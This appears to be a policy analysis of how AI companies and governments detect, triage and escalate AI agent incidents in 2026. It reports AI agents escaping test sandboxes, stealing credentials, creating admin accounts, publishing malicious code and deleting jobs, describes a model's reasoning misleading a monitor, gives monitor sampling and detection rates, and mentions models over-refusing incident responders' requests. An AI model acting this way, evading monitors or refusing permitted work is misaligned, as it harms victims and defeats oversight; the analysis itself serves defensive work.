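The table has only seven rows, and they aren't independent. Five come from Anthropic, and the four intrusions share a cause. The organisations also chose what to disclose. Hoefer explains that a candid report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when, which gives companies a reason to withhold dates like those in the table. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), its October report on the form submissions and similar cases, gives less detail than it otherwise would, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in other organisations' systems. Anthropic also redacted one incident entirely in its August risk report. A Claude model that Anthropic had asked to review the draft rated that incident among the most informative about how Anthropic's models behave.

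Companies could also have a reason to publicise incidents. Out-Law, a legal news service, mentions commentators who suspected a stunt to show off the power of the new models. That seems unlikely to explain most of the entries in the table, since the reports brought criticism from police and Congress.

Searching old records tends to turn up incidents with long detection delays. Suppose a company's agents cause 20 incidents in a year. Monitors stop 12 of them within minutes, which the company treats as routine and doesn't publish. A later search finds five more, three months late on average, and nobody ever finds the other three. The published average detection delay would be three months, although most of the incidents lasted only minutes. It would also leave out the three worst detection failures.

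In a near miss at Anthropic from May 2025 to April 2026, a setting intended for internal use switched off the filters against biological-weapons misuse on the platforms where about 50,000 people gave feedback on its models. The setting also switched off the logging, which helped hide the problem because reviewers had no flagged conversations to look at. When Anthropic later searched the transcripts, it found no clearly concerning misuse, but it concluded that other similar problems it didn't know about were more likely to exist than it had thought.

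These gaps make the length of the detection delays unreliable, but they cast less doubt on the finding that detection takes longer than containment. Even if OpenAI's detection delay was ten times the typical one, detection would still take more than three times as long as containment. Organisations that test agents could therefore reasonably put any additional money into noticing incidents sooner. OpenAI's experience suggests that much of that money should pay for people to interpret alerts, because with only a monitor added, the same staff would still have had to make the same decision. The case is weaker for companies whose agents work for paying customers, since nearly all the dates come from tests.

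### Would containment be as fast in a worse incident?

Stopping a test is easier than most other responses because the organisation owns the computers, no customers depend on the result, and the test can restart later. A company would probably take longer to decide to switch off a product its customers relied on. The wholesaler in the earlier example took three days to decide to suspend its agent.

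Outsiders also did much to limit the harm. Philadelphia's spam filter caught the false tip before it reached the police unit that vets tips. The package index where a Claude model published malicious software removed it after about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it by then. A volunteer rejected the malicious code from AISI's test. AISI admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. The measured response times don't reflect any of this, so they make the organisations' own defences look stronger than they were.

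OpenAI's incident most resembles one that spreads. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's finding that about 700 agents took part over six days. Within 16 hours of the first breach, the agents had stolen a key to Hugging Face's private network. On 19 July, in the five and a half hours between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests, they stole more login details and took control of more machines inside OpenAI. About 13 hours after the alert, OpenAI deleted an administrator account the agents had created. It stopped all use of the main model behind the incident on 25 July, and found and shut down one more version from the same family on 29 July. The response took between six hours and ten days, depending on what counts as containment.

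Containment also takes longer as an incident grows. Suppose the number of affected computers starts at one and doubles every day, while a response team can clean 20 an hour around the clock.

| Days before anyone notices | Computers affected | New ones per hour | Can the team catch up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.2 | Yes, in under half an hour |
| 9 | 512 | 15 | Yes, but slowly |
| 10 | 1,024 | 30 | No |

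In this example, doubling the team's speed would give it only one more day before the incident grew too large for it to contain. Noticing the incident a day sooner would help as much as doubling the team's size. The case for early detection is therefore stronger when a threat is spreading, provided a team is ready to start at once.

Some of the response also has to happen on systems the organisation doesn't control. AISI stopped its own runs in under an hour, but its agents had left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Other agents in the test had found and reused them, and AISI needed GitHub's help to remove what was left. Anthropic was still trying to reach one victim three days after sending its first notice. An organisation could measure this part of its response time before a serious incident with a drill in which staff have to reach an outside company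 at night and get it to block an account.

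## How AI companies sort and escalate suspected incidents

A company that runs millions of tests gets far more signals than its staff can investigate, so it has to choose which ones they look at first. *Triage* means sorting suspected incidents by likelihood and severity to make that choice.

### From a signal to a decision

Triage inside a company has roughly six steps:

1. A signal arrives from a monitor, an employee or someone outside the company.
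2. Software screens it cheaply.
3. A person or a more capable AI model reviews whatever the screen lets through.
4. The reviewer judges how severe the incident would be.
5. The case goes to someone with the authority to act.
6. That person closes it or escalates it, either by starting a response or by taking it to more senior people.

Screening and review raise the estimated probability of an incident for the signals they let through and lower it for the rest. Passing a signal on, like any response, is worthwhile only above a certain probability. This threshold rises from step to step because the steps become more expensive. One more automated check may cost a few cents, so it can be worthwhile even when an incident is very unlikely, while suspending a product requires a much higher probability. As before, the threshold is lower for more severe threats.

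### Searching 481 million transcripts

After finding the fourth intrusion in August, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, which record what a model read, wrote and did. They came from sources including hacking tests, many other kinds of test, training tasks and the logs of helper agents. Anthropic says the first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

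The four incidents involved seven test runs. If each run has one transcript, a transcript picked at random had a 1 in 69 million chance of being one of them. The table shows how that probability changes at each stage of the search, assuming that every stage keeps all seven. Three other assumptions are illustrative and don't come from Anthropic: Claude's review wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless transcripts, a person then clears 99% of those, and finding one of the seven runs is worth $1 million. The last column shows the maximum value of the next step per transcript.

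| Stage | Transcripts left | Chance that one is real | Most worth spending on the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 481 million | 1 in 69 million | 1.5 cents |
| After the cheap screen | 9.2 million | 1 in 1.3 million | 76 cents |
| After Claude's review | About 9,200 | 1 in 1,300 | $760 |
| After a person's review | About 100 | 7% | $71,000 |

The cheapest check comes first because paying a person $20 to read each of the 481 million transcripts would cost almost $10 billion, to find seven runs worth $7 million.

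Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but weak test of the search. A search with a 50% chance of catching each incident would catch all four 6% of the time, and one with an 80% chance would do so 41% of the time. The result therefore makes a very poor search unlikely but is consistent with one that misses an incident in five. The four incidents were also alike, since the same partner had built all the tests, and Anthropic already knew what they looked like. The first stage could have missed an incident that left no sign of internet access.

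### Why the earlier search missed one

Anthropic's first search, in July, covered 141,006 runs of hacking tests. TechSpot reports that the search found three incidents across six runs, or one run in 23,500. That is about 3,000 times the rate in the wider search, so the hacking tests were a sensible place to start. A review that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless transcripts would have produced only 141 false alarms.

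But the search covered only transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. Because there were so many transcripts and the company wanted to disclose quickly, it also relied on an *agentic search*, in which an AI agent decides where to look. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that turned out to have internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and they included a record of the January intrusion.

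The mistake therefore came before the review began. Leaving those transcripts out amounted to assuming they had no chance of containing an incident, and reading the other 141,000 more carefully could not have corrected that. The wider search relied much less on Anthropic's beliefs about which tests could reach the internet. It found nothing new of similar severity, which made Anthropic more confident that it hadn't missed another case like the January one.

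Everyday monitoring can have the same kind of gap. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary on ai.rud.is, one of the company's after-the-fact monitors of internal traffic read all the written reasoning from common agent software. Another read 25% of the high-impact actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other traffic involving tools and about 0.02% of the rest. According to the summary, the hacking incidents all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

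If a monitor samples 0.2% of actions, choosing each one separately, it has an 86% chance of sampling at least one action in a run of 1,000. But it also has to flag the actions it samples. When Anthropic tried its offline monitor on the most worrying intrusion, by Claude Mythos 5, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. At that rate, and treating the actions as independent, a 0.2% sample of a 1,000-action run would have a 2% chance of producing even one flag. The model's written reasoning had misled the monitor. Without it, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions, which would raise the chance to 63%. In this case, withholding the reasoning would have helped far more than modestly increasing the sample.

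In another case in the risk report, Anthropic had no record of what an agent did because it didn't log the AI use of the employee involved. The employee had given the agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led the agent to start helpers with their permission checks turned off, and one helper deleted a large number of jobs. Staff discovered the deletion because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but without a record it can't confirm this, so the severity of the case is uncertain. In August, the company extended offline monitoring to most other internal agent use.

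### Nine thousand false alarms

Even if a review wrongly flagged only 0.1% of 9.2 million harmless transcripts, people would receive about 9,200 false alarms along with the seven real cases. For a flag to be more likely real than false, the review would have to wrongly flag fewer than one harmless transcript in 1.3 million.

Reading all 9,200 flags at 15 minutes each would take 2,300 hours, or almost eight weeks for ten reviewers who each spent 30 hours a week on them. If they read the flags in random order, they would find the first real case after about a week on average and the last after almost seven. Anthropic's incidents were already over, but an ongoing incident would continue to do damage because nobody could start to contain it until a reviewer read its transcript. Anthropic's regular monitoring sends people about 50 cases a week, according to ai.rud.is. At that rate, reviewing 9,200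 flags would take three and a half years.

Another automated review could reduce the number of false alarms. If it made independent errors at the same rate, only about nine would remain. A second copy of the same model wouldn't achieve this, because it would probably misjudge the same transcripts. Each extra review also loses some real incidents. If two independent reviews each catch 90% of incidents, both catch only 81%.

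Anthropic has classifiers that block hacking by customers, and in a later check they flagged more than 40% of the turns in each of the three intrusions the company examined. But Anthropic doesn't use them in its hacking tests because they flag too much there. The test instructions describe an attack, which was probably enough to trigger them. In a hacking test, a flag for hacking is almost no evidence that the test has gone wrong. A monitor for something more specific, such as an unexpected internet connection, gives a much higher likelihood ratio.

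A company can also set its monitor to flag no more than its reviewers can handle. When Anthropic checked the contractors' work from the months without biological-weapons filters, a Claude model flagged only 62 transcripts from about 133 million exchanges, excluding deliberate safety testing. People can read 62 transcripts closely, but a 0.1% flag rate would have produced about 133,000. The small number is reassuring only if the check would have caught most real misuse, because a strict threshold for flagging can also shorten the list by missing real cases.

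In the earlier calculations, the company responds whenever the expected saving exceeds the cost. But if people can read only 50 cases a week, the threshold is in effect the score of the 51st-ranked case, which goes unread however much damage it might do.

### Paying for reviewers

The time that flags wait depends on how close the reviewers are to their limit. Suppose a team can review 50 flags a week, and flags arrive at random and take varying amounts of time. A standard formula for queues then gives

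average time until a review is finished = 1 / (reviews possible per week − flags per week)

in weeks.

| Flags per week | Average time until reviewed |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.3 days |
| 40 | 0.7 days |
| 45 | 1.4 days |
| 49 | 7 days |
| 55 | Keeps growing, as five more flags pile up each week |

Suppose the company buys a more sensitive monitor that notices incidents a day sooner but raises the number of flags from 40 to 49 a week. The wait for review grows by more than six days, so the total delay is about five days longer than before. If the company also hires 20% more reviewers, enough to handle 60 flags a week, the wait stays at around 0.6 days and the company keeps the benefit of earlier detection. The cost of the monitor therefore includes the cost of those extra reviewers.

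A backlog lengthens the detection delay because flags sit unopened. It also lengthens the decision delay because the people who open new flags are usually the ones investigating the old ones.

Triage competes with early warning and response for money and staff. Money spent on reviewers can't go to better monitors or more engineers to contain incidents, and the people best able to judge odd agent behaviour may also be needed for containment. The square-root rule assumes that the difficulty of each stage is fixed. But triage gets harder when extra detection produces more flags, so the rule allocates too much to detection unless the new flags are also more precise.

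In spring 2026 Anthropic had too few people to handle one such queue. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company checks *training environments*, the practice tasks on which a model earns rewards as it learns. Some have flaws that let a model cheat. Automated monitors flagged suspect environments and a person had to review each one, but the company was building environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes for about a month and rebuilt the review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments then in use and returned them to use only after someone had fixed them.

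Around the same time, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had met them by early summer. Staff reassigned like this act as a reserve. But Anthropic says it overlooked its tests in the security work, especially those built by outside partners. The intrusions came from those tests, so the large reserve did little good because nobody had thought to assign it to them.

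### Severity labels and the order of the queue

In the models, severity is an amount of money or harm that can take any value. Companies and governments more often use a few severity labels, which are quick to assign and easy to discuss but can rank cases in the wrong order.

Suppose a reviewer has two cases. Case A has a 5% chance of being real, would cost $100,000 a day if it is, and takes ten hours to check. Case B has a 60% chance of being real, would cost $5,000 a day and takes two hours. A rule that sorts by the worst possible damage puts A first. A better measure is

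priority = P(real) × damage per day / hours needed to check

This gives A a priority of 500 and B a priority of 1,500. If the reviewer works without a break and can stop the damage as soon as each check is done, the expected damage is $2,750 with B first and about $3,580 with A first. If A would cost $1 million a day, its priority would be 5,000 and it should go first. A scale that labels everything above $50,000 a day "high" would rate both versions of A the same. The measure also puts incidents that are already over near the back of the queue, unless they might happen again or a victim still needs to be told.

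NIST, NSA and CISA ask organisations to set clear indicators, criteria and severity scores for both control incidents and near misses. They say severity can depend on what the agent did without instruction and how much it affected systems inside or outside the organisation. They leave the scores to future work, so for now a company following the guidance has to design its own scale. Near misses are harder to score because they may do no damage, so the score has to reflect what could have happened.

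Anthropic's published assessment of three of the intrusions uses colours from green to red to rate behaviours such as how each model treated evidence that its surroundings were real. Anthropic calls the ratings subjective. They show how worrying each model's conduct was, which is useful for deciding what to fix in training. Although they resemble a severity scale, they don't measure damage or urgency, so they couldn't be used to decide which incidents to handle first.

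The risk report also labels whole categories of threat. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic raised its rating for the danger of models acting against human intentions in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", mainly because of the incident at AISI, even though it thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low". These labels don't show how far the company's estimate moved. Probabilities would have shown this, although they might also have suggested more precision than Anthropic had.

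### Signals lost on the way up

A reviewer who recognises a real incident may still have to convince several other people before anyone acts. *Organizational warning systems* (Lakats and Paté-Cornell, 2004) models this problem for organisations that run complex, dangerous systems. Someone has to observe a signal, decide whether it matters and pass it on accurately to a person who can act. Meanwhile the system may be getting worse, which leaves that person fewer options when the warning arrives.

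Lakats and Paté-Cornell's model calculates how long the organisation takes to notice, judge and communicate the signal and, in parallel, how the accident progresses through stages with given probabilities, much like the wholesaler's threat. They measure the warning system's value by how much it reduces risk. They then look for the best combination of signals to watch, people in the chain, filtering along the way and level of management that responds, allowing for errors in communication. Their very simple example is the inspection and maintenance of an aeroplane.

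A calculation shows why the chain matters. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of threats, a reviewer passes on 80% of those, a team leader passes on 80% of what the reviewer sends, and an executive acts on 90% of what the team leader sends. Each step takes a day, and harm has a 10% chance of beginning each day.

| | Warnings that lead to action | Action before harm begins |
|---|---|---|
| Original chain | 52% | 34% |
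| With a perfect monitor | 58% | 38% |
| Without the team leader | 65% | 47% |

Removing the team leader from the chain helps more than perfecting the monitor, because every warning arrives a day sooner and one fewer person can stop it. But the team leader keeps false alarms away from the executive. If the extra false alarms made the executive act on fewer than 65% of real warnings instead of 90%, the company would be better off keeping the team leader in the chain. As a compromise, reviewers could take apparently severe cases straight to the executive and send the rest through the team leader.

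OpenAI missed warning signs at two stages of its reporting chain. On-call staff dismissed the June alert, and the leaders who let the tests resume in July had not heard about the agents' message board.

### Closing a case

Reviewers can close a case that they should have kept open. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed flagged training environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use too long. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing flags.

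How often that habit leads to mistakes depends partly on the base rate. Suppose 10% of environments are flawed, and a monitor catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others. A flagged environment then has a 64% chance of being flawed, so a reviewer who assumed that most flags were noise would usually be wrong. The same assumption would be right for flags in the transcript search, where about 1 in 1,300 would be real. Reviewers who move between queues need to know the base rate for each one.

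Incentives can also favour closing a case. A reviewer who upholds a flag delays a colleague's work immediately, but a wrong dismissal may cause harm only months later, when nobody connects it with the reviewer. Anthropic publishes a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, and on protecting people who report them from retaliation. This lowers the personal risk of escalating a serious breach, but probably has little effect on how reviewers handle hundreds of routine flags. Checking a random sample of closed cases would improve routine reviews more, because reviewers would know that someone might find their mistakes.

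The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that a company's legal duty to report an incident begins only when it knows about the incident, and that finding out is expensive. This gives companies an incentive to look less hard, so that they have less to report. Triage also produces probabilities, while a reporting deadline has to run from a specific moment when the company counts as knowing. A company could count the deadline from when a case passes a set probability, such as 50%, and record that time. Otherwise staff have a reason to delay concluding that an incident occurred. A deadline can still help by forcing someone to decide about a case that might otherwise sit in the queue for weeks.

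Closing cases one at a time can also throw away evidence. Suppose an account has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used for an attack, and it makes ten requests that an attacker is each twice as likely to make as an ordinary customer. Any one request raises the probability only to 1 in 5,000, and a reviewer would rightly close the case. If the requests are independent, all ten together raise it to 9%. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic has caught several attacks only by looking across many requests, and is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. This would improve triage but reduce privacy for customers who had arranged for Anthropic to keep nothing.

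### Power to stop an agent, and drills

The US guidance recommends that organisations build ways to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly when they detect an incident or a near miss. It also recommends a written policy that sets out the response to defined scenarios, and software to enforce it. Organisations can then make some decisions before an incident, so the person on duty doesn't have to work out the threshold under pressure.

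When Anthropic's new classifier for its tests detects an attempt to break out of a test environment, or an unexpected internet connection, it blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a person. This reverses the usual order of triage. A false alarm ends only one test run, so the company can set the threshold very low. The alert may still wait in a queue, but the agent isn't running in the meantime.

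For coding agents, Anthropic brings in a person more gradually. A classifier can deny single actions, and after three denials in a row the software asks the user whether to approve the action. How well a fixed count works depends on the classifier. In Anthropic's replay of the intrusions, the classifier would have denied 66% of the actions in one case and 7% in another. If denials were independent, any given three consecutive actions would have a 29% chance of all being denied in the first case and a 0.03% chance in the second. The rule would have alerted someone to the first intrusion almost at once, but might never have alerted anyone to the second.

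The guidance also calls for drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. AI companies have taken part in some of these drills with the government. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes exercises in which participants talked through an incident. The second exercise tested a draft playbook for sharing information and working together. Cisco took part in one of the exercises and lists OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA among the other participants.

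Playbooks cost less than most other measures. The industry leaders, officials and experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness, but did not place them among the ten most important areas. They ranked sharing information about incidents second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Just over 20 people contributed, so the exact order means little.

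In a discussion exercise, everyone already knows that something has happened, so the exercise doesn't test the stages where signals get lost. A company could test those stages by inserting a copy of an old incident into its monitors' normal traffic, telling only the organisers, and timing how long the news takes to reach someone with the authority to stop the agent. Repeating the drill in a week with twice the usual number of alerts would show whether the company has enough reviewers.

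## Government choices between watching for threats and building general response capacity

A government usually learns of an AI incident only after a company has triaged it, which leaves less time to act. The government can try to learn sooner, or build responses that would work for many kinds of incident. In August 2026, a former US security chief argued for better warning, and a research group argued for general response capacity.

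### The case for watching

Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, argues for watching for threats in Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies held many of the warning signs, including a memo about people of interest at Arizona flight schools, but nobody connected them in a way that led to action. She thinks the AI incidents of summer 2026 are similarly easy to dismiss because they did no major harm.

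She proposes a weekly AI risks council. Technical leaders from the AI companies would meet senior intelligence and security officials to review incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of foreign and openly published models. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was, and what to do now if it were true. Their assessment would go to one White House official with the power to order more government tests, convene an emergency response or alert the president to the gravest risks.

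The council's main advantage is that it could combine signals. Suppose the prior probability of a serious threat is 1%, and three organisations each hold a signal that is three times as likely if a threat is developing as if none is. Each organisation alone would put the probability at 3%. If the signals are independent, a council that saw all three would put it at 21%, which could easily justify a response that 3% would not. If all three signals came from the same source, the council's estimate would also be 3%.

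The incidents of 2026 give the proposal some support. Anthropic found three of its intrusions only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and a council could make such disclosures routine. A council that met weekly would also have had two meetings between OpenAI's June alert and the intrusion at Hugging Face. But OpenAI's on-call staff had dismissed the alert, so probably nobody would have raised it.

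Easterly's other examples are the Challenger explosion, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima meltdown. All of them ended in disaster, so they can't show how often equally worrying signs come to nothing. A council that looked each week for the most dangerous plausible story would produce 52 such stories a year, and officials would soon discount them. It would help to give each story a probability and a cost of responding.

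The US government already has a group that does part of what Easterly's council would do. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes how AI developers and essential services use it to share information about software vulnerabilities and coordinate responses. A direct line to the White House would mean fewer people have to pass on a warning, but it could also let politics influence which warnings get through. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) describes concerns about independence because staff at the Commerce Department's AI centre now report informally to a White House office.

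### The case for preparing without ranking threats

In their August paper, Mengesha and colleagues argue that governments can't rank future AI threats reliably enough to prepare for them one at a time. Forecasts of AI progress do change a lot. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that a large expert survey gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, 13 years earlier than a survey from the previous year. Prediction markets and models based on computing power pointed to the 2030s.

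The response a threat requires is easier to define than the threat's likelihood is to estimate. If an unreleased model copied itself to rented computers, a government would need a way to detect it, an agency in charge and the legal power to make the computers' owner shut them down. It would need all of these whether the chance of such an escape was 1% or 20%.

The method for finding such requirements has four steps:

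1. Choose scenarios for their variety instead of their likelihood. Mengesha and colleagues use four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. For each class they pick three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations.
2. List what a government might do as pairs of an action and a target, such as containing a deployed model. They list 65 of these capabilities.
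3. Rate each capability in each scenario. Raters first ask whether the scenario calls for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score its effectiveness and side effects from one to three.
4. Apply a decision rule. A "no-regret" rule, for example, counts the scenarios in which a capability helps without severe side effects.

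The pilot ranked 13 capabilities. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under most ranking rules, but the order changed when the ranking counted only capabilities that could alter the course of the crisis. By that standard, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing a deployed model in 32%. Coordination therefore seems to help in almost every scenario but is rarely enough on its own.

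Raters in the pilot judged that a government would need a capability it couldn't improvise in 62% of the combinations of capability and scenario for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power. The shares were lower for biological threats (38%) and cyber threats (36%), where existing institutions can do more of what is needed. The rating rules may exaggerate these gaps, because raters had to assume that the government lacked any other capability that the rated one depended on.

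Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If each of the 12 worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all of them would work together only 28% of the time. At 99% each, the figure would be 89%. A government that spread its money thinly over all 12 might therefore gain very little. It might do better to cover a few scenarios completely, but it would then have to choose which ones, which requires some of the ranking the method is supposed to avoid.

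Giving every scenario equal weight still relies on prediction. A capability that helps in six of eight scenarios ranks above one that helps in two, even if those two account for most of the risk. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of scenarios implicitly weights the risks, but they prefer this method because anyone can inspect the list and object to it.

### What the pandemic example supports

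Their main historical example is the UK's response to COVID-19. An influenza pandemic topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but preparations for it did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19, and the response was ineffective.

The register correctly listed a pandemic as a leading risk but misdescribed how the disease would behave. The example is good evidence against preparing for one detailed scenario, but weaker evidence against ranking broad types of threat. A government that had ignored the ranking might have prepared even less for pandemics. For AI, governments could reasonably rank cyberattacks above some other threats while building defences that don't depend on how the attack spreads. The pilot tentatively supports this, since scenarios within one class differed about as much as scenarios from different classes.

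Formal rankings can also leave out new threats. The UK's national security risk assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away and those less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. The UK also treats AI as a long-term pressure instead of a possible sudden crisis, so a novel AI emergency could easily fall outside the assessment.

### Threats that leave no time to respond

General response capacity helps only if a government can use it before the harm is done. Suppose a government's general response takes 30 days to work. A preparedness programme could cut this to 10 days, or a monitoring programme could give 15 more days' notice of one threat the government chooses to watch.

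| Notice without monitoring | 30-day response | 30-day response, threat monitored | 10-day response | 10-day response, threat monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 days | In time | In time | In time | In time |
| 20 days | Too late | In time | In time | In time |
| 2 days | Too late | Too late | Too late | In time |
| None, and no earlier signs to monitor | Too late | Too late | Too late | Too late |

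The faster response deals with the 20-day threat even if nobody predicted it, whereas monitoring helps only if the government chose to watch for it. Monitoring the two-day threat is useful only once the response is fast. With these numbers, if the two programmes cost the same, the government should improve its response first and then monitor the threats it is still too slow to handle. The order could change if monitoring were much cheaper or one threat were much more dangerous than the others.

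Neither programme helps with the last threat. If an AI agent deletes a database in seconds, or a thief has already copied a model's weights, a government can only limit the consequences. Money is better spent on prevention in these cases, but capability-based planning could hide the need for it. The method ranks capabilities by the number of scenarios in which they help, so a scenario in which nothing helps has no effect on the ranking. The pilot found one scenario in which none of the rated capabilities was indispensable. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that such a result could mean either that the list is missing a capability or that emergency response can't solve the problem. A government using the method should list these scenarios separately for whoever funds prevention.

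The two positions overlap. Mengesha and colleagues count detection and monitoring among the capabilities a government needs, and they want it to revisit its plan at agreed signposts, but they don't say what should trigger new spending. Sarma and colleagues suggest some triggers, such as AI systems completing multi-week software projects on their own, or AI automating more than half of AI research. They also warn that annual assessments would be too slow if the most powerful systems arrive in the late 2020s.

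The Hugging Face intrusion exposed a gap in general response capacity that has little to do with prediction. According to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), the company had to use a Chinese model to investigate the attack because American models refused too many of its requests. Governments and AI companies could agree in advance which incident responders get models with fewer restrictions. This would help with many cyber incidents, whether caused by people or by AI.

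### When to involve other countries

A government that learns of an incident must also decide whether to alert others. In April 2026 a research team proposed a framework for this, which Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, describe and test. It has eight criteria, which an assessor works through in order:

1. Was AI a cause?
2. Do existing rules exclude the incident, for instance because it is military?
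3. Did AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone take a model's weights, or did the developer lose control?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with recent ones? If so, the assessor treats them as a group.
5. Has harm in a recognised category reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
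8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The answers lead to one of three results: escalate, meaning countries need to coordinate; alert, meaning sharing information or offering help; or discard.

An incident that meets the third criterion goes straight to escalation, even if no harm has been confirmed. The idea comes from the World Health Organization, whose rules require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues think such triggers are justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the resulting harm. For example, a developer may know that someone stole its model but not what the thief did with it.

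The framework was tested by applying it to ten incidents, most of them documented cases, and then varying the details. Five were classified as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The framework worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude.

The written severity scale didn't fully support two of the five escalations. One involved sexualised deepfakes, which users of the Grok chatbot produced at up to 6,700 an hour. The other involved psychological harm from chatbots, with about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showing risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Neither case reached level 4 in any category, although both reached level 3 in several. The scale has no way to combine categories, so an assessor who followed it strictly might not have escalated either case.

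The order of the questions can also block an urgent warning. The framework excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. The question about AI's role comes before the weapons trigger, but investigators may not be able to answer it until much later. A lower standard of proof for the three immediate triggers would reduce this problem but cause more false alarms.

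Ongoing harm is even harder to handle. Chatbots may harm some users in many countries every week, so the criteria for international spread would always be met, and the framework would produce either a permanent alarm or none. Gomez and colleagues propose raising an alarm when the rate of harm rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. Nobody can do this for AI yet, because companies measure such harms differently and don't publish continuous figures.

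Ten cases are too few to show how often the framework would raise false alarms, and the team that designed it also judged the results. The test also shows that company data aren't enough. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered a Russian propaganda campaign that AI companies could not have detected by pooling their own records. This is a good reason to include intelligence officials in a council like Easterly's.

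### What reporting deadlines leave time to do

Developers see most threats first, so a government's options depend on how soon developers have to report them. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the act, developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident from when they determine that one has occurred, or learn enough to reasonably believe so, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). California's SB 53 allows 15 days from discovery, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes New York's deadline as one of the most contentious points in the negotiations.

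The table shows how much an incident would grow between discovery and reporting if it kept spreading, the company reported at the last permitted moment, and every deadline ran from discovery.

| Deadline | Where it applies | Growth if it doubles daily | Growth if it doubles weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | New York and California, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 times | 1.1 times |
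| 2 days | EU, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 4 times | 1.2 times |
| 72 hours | New York, other critical incidents | 8 times | 1.3 times |
| 10 days | EU, a death | 1,024 times | 2.7 times |
| 15 days | California, other critical incidents; EU, other serious incidents | 32,768 times | 4.4 times |

If an incident doubles daily, the response team in the earlier example could easily contain it after 72 hours but not after ten days. If the reporting deadline were 10 or 15 days and the company had not already contained the incident, a government could do little except warn victims and investigate. Even a report after 15 days could be useful for an incident that doubles weekly.

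On 9 October 2026, White House officials told all AI companies to disclose incidents "immediately" and called this "not optional", according to Curi, Caputo and Fried's *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026). The statement didn't specify when the reporting period starts or what the penalty for delay would be. A month earlier, Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that the administration's framework had no process for reporting incidents publicly.

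A shorter reporting deadline does not speed up detection. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false police tip. If both states' rules had applied to the incident, the report would have been due on 1 October in New York and 13 October in California, only 12 days apart.

The definition of a reportable incident can matter more than the deadline for reporting it. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), theft of a model's weights or loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Another category covers catastrophic harm from a single incident, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Only the category for a model deceiving its developer to get around controls requires no harm, but the deception must materially increase the risk of catastrophe and occur outside tests designed to elicit it. Axios reports that the state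 laws would not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion.

New York's original bill covered more incidents before lawmakers narrowed it. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* shows that it included a model acting without a user's request and the theft of model weights, if there was clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. New York now has a fairly short reporting deadline for a small class of incidents, many of which would be obvious without a report, although AI's role in them might not be. The original definition would have provided much more early warning.

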